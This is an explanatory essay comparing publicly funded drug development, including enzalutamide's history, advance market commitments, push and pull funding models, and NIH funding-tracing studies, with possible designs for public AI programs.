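# Lessons from publicly funded drug development for public AI programs

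## How drug development is funded and what counts as a public AI program

Publicly funded drug development means spending government, charitable or international money to bring new medicines and vaccines into use. For decades public bodies have mostly paid for laboratory research and left private companies to turn the results into products. They have also run their own drug projects, promised to buy vaccines that did not yet exist, and set up crash programs in emergencies. Governments now face similar choices about artificial intelligence (AI). They can build their own systems, adapt existing ones, or pay others for tools that make AI safer.

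### One drug from laboratory to pharmacy

Enzalutamide is a prostate cancer drug that the Japanese company Astellas sells as Xtandi. It went through all the usual stages of development, and a long dispute over its price has left an unusually full record of who paid for them.

Work on enzalutamide began around 2000 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Many advanced prostate tumors keep growing after hormone treatment because their cells still respond to male hormones through a protein, the androgen receptor. According to the review *Enzalutamide therapy for advanced prostate cancer*, researchers screened nearly 200 related compounds in human cancer cells that made too much of this protein. They tested two in animals, where both shrank tumors, and chose enzalutamide because it worked by mouth and lasted longer in the blood. In *The Drug Development Process*, the Food and Drug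 Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs in the US, describes this preclinical stage as laboratory and animal testing to answer basic questions about safety. The money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from the Department of Defense, and from the Prostate Cancer Foundation, a charity that describes its part in *Out of the Box*.

In August 2005, UCLA licensed its patents to the company Medivation, which asked the FDA in June 2007 for permission to test the drug on people. These dates come from *Xtandi (INN enzalutamide) Timeline* by Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that has campaigned for cheaper copies of the drug.

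Human trials normally have three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a small group to find a safe dose. In phase 2 they look for signs that it works, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Medivation combined the first two phases in a trial of enzalutamide in 140 men. The review *Enzalutamide: A New Agent for the Prostate Cancer Treatment Armamentarium* reports that patients tolerated up to 240 milligrams, but that the benefit leveled off somewhere above 150. Eight men stopped treatment because of seizures, rashes, a heart attack and other problems, all at doses above the 160 milligrams the FDA later approved.

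The phase 3 trial of enzalutamide, with 1,199 patients, started in October 2009. That same week Medivation brought in Astellas, which paid $110 million upfront and promised up to $655 million more if the drug met development and sales targets. The two companies funded the trial. Its results, published as *Increased survival with enzalutamide in prostate cancer after chemotherapy*, showed that the drug prolonged life. Five of the patients who took it, or 0.6%, had seizures.

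Medivation applied for approval of enzalutamide in May 2012 and got it 101 days later. Companies help pay for the FDA's review through user fees, as described by Friends of Cancer Research, a patient advocacy organization. They also pay for manufacturing and often for part of the monitoring after a drug goes on sale. The FDA keeps monitoring drugs once patients are using them because no trial is large or long enough to reveal every risk. For enzalutamide, it required a further study in patients prone to seizures, with data due in 2019, as Pharmaceutical Business Review reported at the time.

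How much the public paid to develop enzalutamide (Xtandi) depends on what is counted. The Department of Defense's *March-in Rights Request by KEI to NIH and DoD Pertaining to Xtandi*, written to oppose a petition over the drug's price, puts the Army's grant to UCLA at $343,125, of which the university spent $170,193 before the researcher moved away. It adds that the project's progress report contained nothing that looked directly relevant to enzalutamide, although UCLA named the grant as a source of funding for the invention. Brown (2026), who argues for a state drug developer in *A Public Option for Pharmaceutical R&D*, gives a far larger figure of over $74 million from the NIH and the Department of Defense by the end of phase 2. Part of the gap comes from shared infrastructure, because the department paid for coordinators and common data standards at a network of 13 academic institutions,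 which ran eight early trials of the drug. The department thought it highly likely that enzalutamide would have won approval without the network, though perhaps later.

Across the whole industry, public money also goes mainly to early research and company money mainly to trials, but the division is not strict. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH...* (2025) reports that companies spent $116 billion on drug research and development in 2022, about two-thirds of it on trials and related work. The NIH spent $43 billion in 2020, about 80% on preclinical research and 15% on trials. But the remaining third of company spending came to $40 billion, more than the NIH's whole preclinical budget. Late trials can also have mixed funding. *Counting the cost of public and philanthropic R&D funding* found 13 trials of the cancer drug olaparib, of which industry alone financed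 nine, a mix of industry, government and charity financed three, and one declared no funding.

About 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, so a company has to test roughly eight drugs in people for each one approved. The share that fails at each stage is called attrition, and revenue from approved drugs has to cover the cost of the failures. It also has to make up for the returns investors forgo while they wait, since a drug takes about seven years to get from phase 1 to approval. If investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere, $100 million spent ten years before approval has cost them about $259 million by the time the drug is approved. Economists call the money spent the out-of-pocket cost, and the total including the forgone return the capitalized cost. Estimates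 of the average cost of a new drug, including failures and forgone returns, range from under $1 billion to over $2 billion.

### Patents and what they leave out

Companies accept these odds because of patents. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the date of filing. Regulators also refuse to approve copies of a drug for certain periods. Since a pill usually costs little to make, a company without competitors can charge far more than its production costs. UCLA filed the first enzalutamide patent in May 2006, so more than six of its 20 years had passed before the drug went on sale.

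According to the Congressional Budget Office, a company sets a drug's price to bring in the most money from then on, regardless of what it has already spent on research. Research depends on the revenue that companies expect before they start. The prostate cancer drug enzalutamide had a list price of $189,800 a year in the United States in 2022, compared with about $33,000 in Canada or Australia, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *The government could force a price cut for this prostate cancer drug* (2022).

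Public funding did not change that. US law lets universities own and license what they invent with federal money, but the government keeps "march-in rights", which let it make the owner license the invention to someone else in certain circumstances. The petitioners argued that a price several times higher than abroad was such a circumstance. The NIH and the Department of Defense both refused in 2016, and the department warned that investors would avoid publicly funded inventions if the government used march-in rights to control prices. No agency had ever used these rights for any purpose, so neither side had a precedent to cite.

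Patents reward sales, so they work badly when sales are a poor measure of a medicine's value. The clearest example is diseases of the poor, such as sleeping sickness and river blindness. A monopoly on a treatment for these diseases is worth little because the patients cannot pay.

Pandemics pose a different problem, because nobody knows when one will come. Once it does, a government buying for a whole country can force the price down after companies have invested, and companies that foresee this will invest less. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The resulting loss to society can be enormous. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?*, cite an estimate that COVID-19 was costing the United States $26 billion a day, and no vaccine maker could charge close to the value of ending the pandemic.

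Good medical practice holds down sales of new antibiotics. Bacteria become resistant to drugs that doctors use widely, so doctors keep the newest ones in reserve for infections that nothing else can treat. Keeping a drug in reserve preserves its medical value, but the patent holder earns money only when the drug is sold.

By Brown's count, only about 22% of roughly 19,000 recognized human diseases have an FDA-approved treatment. Patents are not to blame for all of the untreated diseases, since nobody yet knows how to treat many of them.

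### Push funding, pull funding and four public routes

Public funders can fill such gaps in two basic ways. With push funding, they pay for attempts whether or not these succeed, as the Army did with its grant to UCLA. With pull funding, they pay only for success, for example by contracting to buy a set number of vaccine doses if a regulator authorizes the vaccine.

The Congressional Budget Office considers push funding better suited to work that has a high risk of failure and returns too little to attract investors. But a push funder cannot see a company's true costs and may pay more than it needs to. A promise to buy is more attractive when several technical approaches exist and nobody knows which is best, or when the government intends to buy large amounts anyway.

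Public money has funded drug development in four ways. Research grants are the oldest and largest. They go mainly to universities, and someone else usually has to develop the findings into drugs.

A second route is for a nonprofit or state body to develop the drug itself. Product development partnerships, such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, are nonprofits that manage drug projects with public and charitable money and use their partners' laboratories and factories. Brown wants the United States to create a national institute that would take drugs from research to approval.

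Purchase commitments, the main form of pull funding, come in two kinds. An advance purchase agreement is a contract with a named company to buy a set quantity if its product wins authorization. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, open to any company, to subsidize each unit buyers order if the product meets a set specification and sells below a price cap.

Emergency programs such as Operation Warp Speed for COVID-19 vaccines combine push and pull funding under one command. They also make at-risk investments, building factories or stock before anyone knows whether the product works. Vaccines usually take ten years or more to develop, and fewer than 7% of the candidates developed by sponsors outside industry are ever licensed, so backing several at once is expensive. D'Souza and colleagues argue that the expense makes sense only for an urgent problem of national importance with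 a concrete technical solution. Without urgency, a funder does better to try the most promising idea first and learn from the result.

### What a public AI program makes

Advocates define "public AI" by its principles. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes the idea, asks for public access, public accountability and permanent public goods. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) also calls for commitments from private companies and public money for the whole life of a model, including the cost of running it. For a comparison with drugs, it is more useful to define a public AI program by who pays and what they get. In such a program, a government, an international body or a publicly funded nonprofit pays for any of three quite different products (AI systems, computing or safety tools) to serve public aims.

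The most ambitious product is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, have a similar aim. A more modest product is a model for public services and research. A public body either trains it for a particular need or adapts it from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download. One of Tan and colleagues' examples is GPT-SW3, a Swedish model for the Nordic languages, which its developers trained mainly with public computing grants.

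The third possible product is safety and verification tools, which are methods and software for testing what a model can do, finding dangerous behavior, or checking that a developer has kept to an agreement. Tan and colleagues describe a proposed scale for audits that runs from level 1, which is limited outside testing, to level 4, which would be strong enough to support an international treaty. They write that private audits are mostly at level 1.

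These products differ most in cost, because of how training works. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, computers repeatedly feed it fragments of text, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text would then need 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 5,000 specialized chips about five weeks at 400 trillion operations per second each. Developers also pay for electricity, data, engineers and the experiments that precede the main run. After pretraining, they use human ratings and practice tasks to make the model useful and better behaved, a stage called post-training. Running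 the finished model for the public requires more chips for as long as people use it.

### Why people compare the two fields

Drugs and AI models both require heavy spending before anyone knows how good the product will be. Both are cheap to copy afterwards, though an AI model, unlike a pill, remains expensive to use. In both fields, companies build on public research and then control the results. The Public AI Network makes this complaint about AI in much the same terms as Brown does about medicines, and both cite Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott's *The Public Option*. Some harms in either field appear only after release. The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development has added to interest in the comparison, and people have called for similar missions against Alzheimer's disease and climate change.

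The comparison between drugs and AI models has limits. The FDA judges a drug for a specific use in specific patients, but a general AI model has no single use to test. A frontier model may also fall behind newer ones within a year, while an approved drug can stay useful for decades.

Evidence on the drug side comes in six kinds, which answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
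|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Which way of paying should work best, given certain costs, risks and knowledge? | Whether real companies and agencies behave as the model supposes |
| Tracing studies, which follow grants through papers and patents to products | How often, and at what stage, did public money contribute to new drugs? | The counterfactual: what would have happened without the money |
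| Cost accounts | What did a nonprofit or state developer spend on each product? | What a company would have spent on the same product |
| Program evaluations | Did a purchase scheme bring lower prices, more supply or earlier use? | Whether it would work for a product at an earlier stage |
| Case histories | How did an emergency program save time, and at what risk? | Which of its many simultaneous measures mattered most |
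| Safety investigations | What harm reached patients, and how did anyone notice? | Whether private funding would have led to less harm |

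## Economic models of paying for research and paying for results

Economists developed the case for push and pull funding mainly with vaccines in mind. They start from the hold-up problem, which explains why a company may not invest in a product even when buyers value it far above its cost.

### How the hold-up problem works

A vaccine maker has to pay for a factory before it negotiates the vaccine's price. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) model the consequences of this order using a company, a poor country that needs a vaccine, and a donor that buys it on the country's behalf.

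The company builds its factory before it negotiates a price with the donor, and it cannot recover the money if the negotiation goes badly. By then, it would accept any price above the cost of making a dose rather than leave the factory idle, and the donor knows this. The two sides therefore divide the difference between what a dose is worth to the donor and what it costs to make. The donor does not compensate the company for the factory, because that money is gone whether or not they reach a deal. A company that expects this builds a small factory or none.

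Suppose each dose costs $1 to make, plus $1 for its share of the factory. The donor values the first doses at $10 each, and the value falls by $1 with every further 10 million doses a year, because the neediest children come first. The ideal capacity is 80 million doses a year, where one more dose is worth exactly the $2 it costs. But a company with little bargaining power, which gets only a quarter of the gain on each dose, will build capacity for only 50 million. At that point one more dose is worth $5 and costs $1 to make, so the company's quarter of the $4 gain just covers the $1 for the factory.

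In general, the company stops building when the value of one more dose falls to c + k/b, where c is the production cost of a dose, k is the factory cost per dose, and b is the company's share of the gain. Ideally it would stop at c + k, but it does so only if it receives the whole gain. The donor also loses, because it gets 50 million doses cheaply but never gets the other 30 million. An informal promise of a good price would not help, because the donor can save money by breaking it once the factory exists.

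### Commitments that reward capacity

In 2004 the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments for diseases such as malaria. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes their version as capping the price close to the cost of production, so companies earn their return from the subsidy.

In the formal model, the donor makes its promise binding by putting the money into an account that it cannot use for anything else. If the donor could take the money back, it would treat each subsidy payment as a cost when bargaining, and the company would be no better off than before.

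Even a binding pledge to pay for doses can fail to make a company build more capacity. A $1 billion fund that pays $5 a dose covers 200 million doses. Leaving interest aside, a company that can make 50 million doses a year empties the fund in four years, and one that can make 80 million empties it in two and a half. Both collect the same $1 billion, and if the unspent money earns interest in the account, the slower company loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to build a bigger factory. Kremer and colleagues show that a monopolist installs exactly as much capacity with this kind of fund as without it. The same is true of several competing companies, provided that all the capacity is in use.

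The remedy is to give each company a share of the fund that matches its share of the supply target, so that a company earns more if it builds more capacity. The donors of the first advance market commitment, for a vaccine against pneumococcus (a bacterium that causes pneumonia), adopted this design on the advice of an expert group that included the three economists. The target was 200 million doses a year and the fund held $1.5 billion, so a company that promised 30 million doses a year would secure 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

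An all-or-nothing contract, which pays only if the company supplies the ideal quantity, works better still in theory. Applied to the invented company above, the formulas give these results:

| Arrangement | Capacity, doses a year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 50 million | The company expects the donor to bargain away most of its return |
| Fixed fund, plain subsidy per dose | 50 million | The company collects the whole fund however slowly it produces |
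| Fund divided by promised supply | 64 million | More capacity earns more, but the donor limits the subsidy because it pays it on every dose |
| Payment only for supplying 80 million | 80 million | The company gets nothing extra for a smaller factory |

The all-or-nothing contract would also need a smaller fund, worth about $45 million a year compared with about $90 million if the donor divided the money according to promised supply. But the donor has to know the company's costs and bargaining strength to set the terms, and the company can refuse if it finds them too harsh.

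### Distant and close targets

A vaccine already in late trials is a "technologically close" target. Companies have done most of the research, and the remaining question is how much capacity they will build for poor countries. When a target is "technologically distant", nobody has a working product yet, so the donor first has to persuade someone to start developing one.

The plain subsidy can persuade a company to begin research, even though it can't persuade one to enlarge a factory. A company deciding whether to begin research compares the total reward with the total cost, so the size of the fund matters more than the way it pays out. Suppose research costs $500 million and the company expects to make $200 million from the vaccine without a subsidy. If the donor can recover three-quarters of any subsidy by negotiating a lower price, the company keeps only a quarter, so the fund has to hold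 $1.2 billion to make up the missing $300 million.

Products that are years away are harder to specify, so a contract written ten years ahead may cover a vaccine that passes every technical test but is of little use. The donor is then a poor judge, because its money is locked in an account and it can recover some only by approving the purchase and bargaining for a share. Kremer and colleagues would therefore ask the poor country to pay a small part of the price. A country spending its own money will turn down a useless vaccine, and a company that expects this has a reason to develop a useful one. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge the ethical objection that a country may prefer a less effective vaccine for cultural reasons.

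When a product is close to market, the problem is that the company knows its production costs and the donor does not. The expert group on the pneumococcal vaccine interviewed people in the industry, consultants and its own experts, but still could not narrow the range of possible costs much. Unless the donor is willing to buy less when a company reports high costs, it has to offer enough to satisfy a high-cost company, which gives a low-cost company extra profit. Critics later called the pneumococcal payments a giveaway. In the model, a donor that wants plenty of vaccine cannot avoid giving some extra profit, but this does not show that the actual amount was right.

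When a product is far from completion, it may be too early for either the funder or the company to know what production will cost, so the company can't profit from private knowledge of that cost. In some versions of the model, this saves the funder more than the additional research costs, so the early-stage product is cheaper to support. Politics still favors products near completion, because companies with a nearly finished vaccine lobby harder than those with an early idea, and politicians want results while they are still in office.

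The two kinds of target also call for different numbers of suppliers. The pneumococcal scheme reserved money for later entrants to encourage competition and protect supply. Kremer and colleagues warn that for a distant product, the same policy would weaken the incentive to be first, because the pioneer would share the reward with companies that took less risk.

These results assume that companies maximize profit and that negotiations never break down when a deal would benefit both sides. Under those assumptions, the model can rank contracts, but it cannot establish that a real commitment brought a vaccine forward. The paper concedes that it has no valid counterfactual for the pneumococcal scheme.

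### What it costs to reward a long shot

So far we have assumed that the company knows its product will work if it pays for the research. Most candidates fail, which changes the comparison between push and pull. D'Souza and colleagues give an example with two vaccine candidates that each cost $1 billion to develop and prepare for production. One has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 10% chance.

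A company that gets paid only if it succeeds needs a reward equal to its cost divided by its chance of success. If two drug candidates each cost $1 billion to develop, that is $2 billion for one with a 50% chance and $10 billion for one with a 10% chance. If the funder wants both and must offer both companies the same terms, the reward must be $10 billion. The expected outlay is then $6 billion, because the two chances add up to 60%. Grants covering both companies' costs would total $2 billion.

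The $4 billion difference is the expected profit of the company more likely to succeed, which spends $1 billion for a 50% chance at $10 billion. If the funder knew each company's chances, it could offer that company a reward of $2 billion and the other $10 billion, and its expected spending would fall to $2 billion, the same as with grants. But companies know their own chances better than the funder does, and each would gain by understating them.

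The extra cost comes entirely from including the company that is less likely to succeed. A reward of $2 billion would attract only the other company, at an expected cost of $1 billion. Including both raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 55%, if their outcomes are independent. Under pull funding, that increase costs another $5 billion, which is worth paying only if a success is worth more than $100 billion. With grants, it costs $1 billion, so a success need only be worth more than $20 billion.

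In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) recommend mostly push funding in a pandemic, because a government then wants many companies to try, including some that will probably fail. They also think a buyer can check the cost of building vaccine capacity fairly well. They contrast this with the classic case for an advance market commitment, where money is short, the research is hard, and the funder cannot tell which work deserves support. In that case, it helps that the reward attracts only companies likely to succeed.

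Push funding can also speed up delivery, because it lets a government pay for the factory early. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* that a company with a contract for a billion courses of vaccine at $40 each earns $40 billion whether it delivers them in a month or a year, even though delivering them in a month takes twelve times the capacity. Penalties for lateness are hard to set high enough. When AstraZeneca delivered only a third of 300 million doses to the European Union on time, the EU asked a court for €10 per dose for each day of delay. The judge gave the company new deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total.

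### What grants lose, and the 85/15 mix

The $2 billion figure does not account for two weaknesses of grants. A funder that pays for attempts may not know which researchers are serious, so it can support pet projects while missing good candidates it has never heard of. A company that is reimbursed for its costs also has little reason to keep them down or to stop work that is going badly, and it may charge the program for overheads from other parts of its business.

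Pull funding pays for results rather than for research. In *Quantifying the Social Value of a Universal COVID-19 Vaccine*, Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues (2024) propose an advance market commitment for a vaccine that would work against future variants of the virus. They argue that companies are the best judges of their own abilities and can decide for themselves whether to compete. Pull funding also spares politicians the embarrassment of having paid for a failure.

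The proposed compromise is for the government to reimburse about 85% of a company's investment and leave the company to earn back the other 15% by selling a successful vaccine. Athey and colleagues work through a program with five candidates, each needing $10 billion of production capacity. The government pays $8.5 billion and the company $1.5 billion. The least promising candidate has an 18.4% chance of success, so its company needs a bonus of about $33 on each of the first 250 million courses to break even. The government has to offer the same bonus for all five candidates.

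The expected cost of this program is $53.2 billion, compared with $50 billion if the government reimbursed everything. By the same arithmetic, a program that paid only for success would cost roughly $70 billion, or about 1.4 times as much as full reimbursement. The gap was threefold in the two-company example, but these five candidates' chances of success are much closer together, ranging from 18.4% to 28.8%. A funder therefore overpays more with pull funding when it wants to attract candidates that are less likely to succeed.

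The extra $3.2 billion is the cost of giving companies a stake in the outcome. The calculation does not measure how much padding or how many hopeless projects that stake would prevent. The economists chose 85% as a round number for illustration, and a funder with good auditors and few unknown applicants might reasonably choose a higher figure.

### Choosing candidates that fail for different reasons

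A funder that backs several candidates must also consider whether they might all fail together. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with four COVID-19 vaccines, each with a 28.8% chance of success as of August 2020. If their failures were independent, the chance that all four failed would be 0.712⁴, or 25.7%, and the chance of at least one success would be 74.3%.

But three of the four vaccines used the same technology, an inactivated virus. The 28.8% chance of success is the product of four probabilities estimated by Athey and colleagues: 90% that any COVID-19 vaccine could work, 80% that a given technology would work, 80% that a particular version of it would work, and 50% that a product in phase 3 trials would get through them. The three inactivated-virus vaccines share all of these factors except the last.

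If a vaccine is possible, the three inactivated-virus candidates have a 56% chance of producing at least one success, and the fourth candidate, which uses a different virus as a carrier, has a 32% chance. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is then about 70%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that a vaccine is possible gives an overall chance of 63.1%, well below 74.3%.

The funder can do better by replacing one of the inactivated-virus vaccines with one based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. No licensed vaccine had used mRNA before, so this candidate has only a 21.6% chance of success in the model. The change still raises the chance of at least one success from 63.1% to 65.8%, because an mRNA vaccine can work when inactivated-virus vaccines do not. If having a vaccine early is worth $1 trillion, that increase of 2.7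 percentage points is worth $27 billion.

Each additional candidate adds less. The fifth raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points and the twentieth by 0.2, and the chance can't exceed 90% because a vaccine might prove impossible. Large portfolios are still worthwhile in the model. Going from five candidates to fifteen raises the expected cost from $53.2 billion to $177 billion and the chance of success from about 71% to 86%. The larger portfolio justifies its extra cost if getting vaccines three months sooner is worth at least $825 billion, and Athey and colleagues put the gain at about twice that. In a more detailed version, which lets the government buy different amounts of capacity from each company, the optimal number of candidates for the United States is 27.

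Operation Warp Speed, the US emergency program, backed six vaccine candidates, and five won authorization in the United States or the European Union. In the model, no candidate had more than a 28.8% chance of success, so it would have predicted fewer than two successes. Ahuja and colleagues accept that the result may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated the candidates' chances or how closely their outcomes were linked. If the true chances were higher or the links closer, extra candidates would have added less and the best portfolio would have been smaller. We can't tell from a single pandemic which explanation is right, because linked candidates tend to succeed together as well as fail together.

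The advice to spend more is better supported than the advice to back 27 candidates. Half of the recommended US budget would still have brought 91% of the net benefit, and even that half was more than double what Warp Speed spent on vaccines. More capacity for the few vaccines that worked would also have been valuable, regardless of how well officials had picked them.

Athey and colleagues are also reassured by a second model, which allows for companies that keep their costs secret and gives similar totals. The two models come from largely different teams but are not fully independent, because Christopher Snyder of Dartmouth College is a coauthor of both. He also coauthored the analysis of advance market commitments and the push-pull example, and he and Kremer advised public bodies on how to design such schemes. Anyone can check the algebra, but the success rates in the portfolio examples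 all come from the model of Ahuja and colleagues.

### When an emergency program makes sense

D'Souza and colleagues set five conditions for spending on this scale in an emergency program, which they call an innovation mission:

1. **National importance.** The problem must be very large, and the government must be willing to treat it as one of its top priorities. Otherwise the program will lack the money and authority it needs.
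2. **Time pressure.** Losses mount week by week, or the product loses most of its value after a deadline. An atomic bomb was worth much less to the United States if Germany built one first.
3. **Unusual coordination.** The work cuts across agencies and industries. If one agency can manage it by its normal procedures, it should.
4. **A well-defined technical goal.** People must be able to write down in advance what counts as success.
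5. **An inadequate commercial market.** Private sales must fall far short of the product's value to society. Early COVID-19 vaccine capacity was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, while the highest price the United States paid was $40.

The fourth condition rules out problems that still need basic science. US agencies rate technologies from 1, for basic research, to 9, for products in use, and the best candidates for an emergency program lie in between. mRNA vaccines rated about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. During the Second World War, a US commission developed a flu vaccine in under two years by drawing on research from the 1930s. Similar programs against anthrax and other diseases failed because scientists understood those diseases less well.

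Alzheimer's disease does not qualify, despite the harm it does. A cure would sell extremely well without public help, new cases arrive steadily rather than all at once, and much of the basic science may still be missing. Removing carbon dioxide from the air comes closer to qualifying, because almost all the benefit goes to people other than the buyer and a government could set a target in tons and dollars.

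The conditions come from economic reasoning and a review of past programs, and nobody has tested them on new cases. To find the programs, D'Souza and colleagues asked the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet for important US government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline, removed those that clearly were not missions, and kept those that cost over $1 billion. They did not compare these programs with a matching set of failures, so the conditions are better at ruling out unsuitable problems than at predicting which programs will succeed. Their list includes the Strategic Defense Initiative, which cost $63 billion in 2023 dollars and never put a missile defense system into space.

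## Studies tracing public research money to approved drugs

Emergency programs are rare, and most public money for medicine goes to research grants. When an agency awards a grant, nobody knows which drug it will help create, if any. Researchers who want to know what the grants achieved usually start from approved drugs and work backward to the grants.

### From drugs back to grants

Studies that trace public research money to approved drugs rely on three sets of public records. Scientists name the grants that funded their work in their papers, and the NIH keeps a database linking its grants to the resulting papers. Inventors cite related earlier work, including scientific papers, in their patent applications. Companies must tell the FDA which patents cover a drug's active ingredient, formulation and approved uses, and the FDA publishes the list in its Orange Book. Sampat (2020), in *The government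 and pharmaceutical innovation*, reports an average of about three listed patents per drug.

A drug's link to a grant may be direct or indirect. The link is direct if the grant helped pay for the patented invention, and the patent should acknowledge the grant. Enzalutamide, the prostate cancer drug, has a direct link because UCLA named federal funding as support for its invention. The link is indirect if the patent only cites a paper that the grant supported.

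The Orange Book covers small-molecule drugs, the fairly simple compounds found in most pills. It leaves out most biologics, which are drugs such as antibodies and vaccines that are made with living cells. Many of the best-selling drugs are biologics.

### $187 billion for research, $8 billion for trials

Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, traced funding through medical papers instead of patents. They took 356 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019 and searched a library of medical papers for each drug and its target, the molecule in the body on which it acts (for enzalutamide, the androgen receptor). For each paper with NIH funding, they counted one year of the grant's cost, without counting any year twice. The total was $187 billion. All but two of the 356 drugs, a laxative and a drug that binds metals, had some NIH-funded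 research behind them.

About $156 billion of this, or 83%, paid for research on the drugs' targets rather than the drugs themselves. The search was very broad. It found 1.9 million papers on targets and would count any NIH-funded study of the androgen receptor, whatever its purpose.

The NIH spent an average of $1.44 billion for each drug that was the first to act on a new target, including spending on trials of drugs that failed. But research on a target serves 2.85 drugs on average, and dividing the cost among them lowers the figure to $599 million per drug. Cleary and colleagues base their conclusion that the NIH invested no less than industry on the higher figure. The lower figure is below one of their two industry estimates and within the range of the other.

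Very little of the NIH's money went to testing the drugs in people. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* (Zhou, Jackson and Ledley, 2023) applied the same method to 387 drugs, adding those against infections, and picked out the papers that reported clinical trials. It found that $8.1 billion of the $247 billion the NIH spent on research related to the drugs went to trials. It estimated that the NIH spent about a tenth as much as industry on trials overall, between a fifth and a quarter as much in phases 1 and 2, and about 4% as much in phase 3. More than 90% of the NIH's trial money went to research centers, trial networks and similar programs, and very little to trials that individual scientists had proposed.

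A tenth may be too high for the industry as a whole, because the average for each phase leaves out drugs that got no NIH money in that phase. Spread over all 387 drugs, NIH spending on the three phases was about $19 million per drug, or 4% of the $457 million that companies spent. But the method misses unpublished trials, and for 60 drugs with both NIH and industry figures, NIH spending was 12% of industry's. On any of these estimates, companies paid for most of the testing.

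### Replaying history with a smaller NIH

In 2025 the US administration proposed to cut the NIH's budget by about 40%. That September, the journal *Science* published "What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?" by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat. They asked which of today's drugs depend on research that the NIH could not have funded if its budget had been 40% smaller from 1980 to 2007.

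Panels of scientists score applications to the NIH, and the agency uses the scores to decide which to fund. The resulting priority lists show which funded projects ranked in the lowest 40%, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. Economists called these grants "at risk" and looked for links to them in the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs approved from 2000 to 2023.

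Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) found that 40 of the 557 drugs had patents that acknowledged NIH support, and for 14 of those the support came from an at-risk grant. Far more drugs had indirect links: 331 had a patent citing at least one NIH-funded paper, and 286 had one citing a paper from an at-risk grant.

The figure of 286 does not mean that a smaller NIH would have led to half as many new drugs. If 40% of NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants and patents cited them at random, a drug whose patents cited only four NIH-funded papers would have an 87% chance of a link to an at-risk grant. The actual share was 86% (286 of 331). The economists therefore also applied a stricter test, counting only drugs for which at least a quarter of the papers cited came from at-risk grants. They found 65 such drugs, or 12%. The threshold is arbitrary, since one paper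 can be essential to a drug while a dozen others are only background.

Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, reports no evidence that drugs linked to low-scoring grants differed in quality from other drugs. Of the 40 drugs with direct links, 14 (35%) were linked to at-risk grants, close to those grants' share of all grants, so the panels' scores did little to identify the grants that led to drugs. The sample is small, however, and Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a review of research on NIH funding, cites a larger study in which better-scoring grants produced more papers and patents.

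The study could understate the damage from a smaller NIH because it leaves out biologics, grants awarded after 2007, discoveries that reached a drug through a chain of later papers, and scientists who would have left research for lack of money. It could also overstate the damage, because charities or companies might have paid for some of the lost work, and other laboratories might have made the same discoveries later.

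### What counts as a publicly funded drug

The NIH helped fund between 7% and 99% of new drugs, depending on the definition. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* (Ledley and Cleary, 2023) provides another estimate, based on patents that keep competitors off the market.

| What counts as public funding | Share of drugs | Drugs studied |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges NIH support | 7% | 557 small-molecule drugs, approved 2000–2023 |
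| An NIH-funded patent helps keep competitors out | 11% | Drugs approved 2010–2019 |
| A patent cites at least one NIH-funded paper | 59% | 557 small-molecule drugs, approved 2000–2023 |
| The NIH helped pay for a published trial | 62% | 387 drugs, approved 2010–2019 |
| The NIH funded a paper on the drug or its target | 99% | 356 drugs, approved 2010–2019 |

The low percentages matter for legal rights because the government can claim rights only in inventions it helped to fund. They are somewhat too low because universities do not always declare public support in their patents, as the law requires. The high percentages reflect public funding of the knowledge that companies draw on. Neither set of percentages measures how many drugs would not exist without the NIH.

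Patent citations are weak evidence of whether inventors used public research. Applicants cite papers for the legal purpose of showing what is new in their invention, so a patent may cite work that the inventors never used and omit work that inspired them. Surveys of companies avoid this problem. In the largest one, which Sampat describes, 41% of research projects in the drug industry used findings from public research and 12% built on a public prototype. This fits the patent data, in which indirect links far outnumber direct ones.

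Case histories can sometimes show that a discovery was necessary. A patent on the leukemia drug Gleevec cites research from an at-risk grant. The drug's developer, Brian Druker, told Fierce Biotech in *'Alternative history' of the NIH* that his work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research. Scientists first had to find BCR-ABL, the abnormal protein that drives the disease, which required ways to map and clone genes. Druker's account is good evidence that the field was essential, but it can't show whether any particular grant was.

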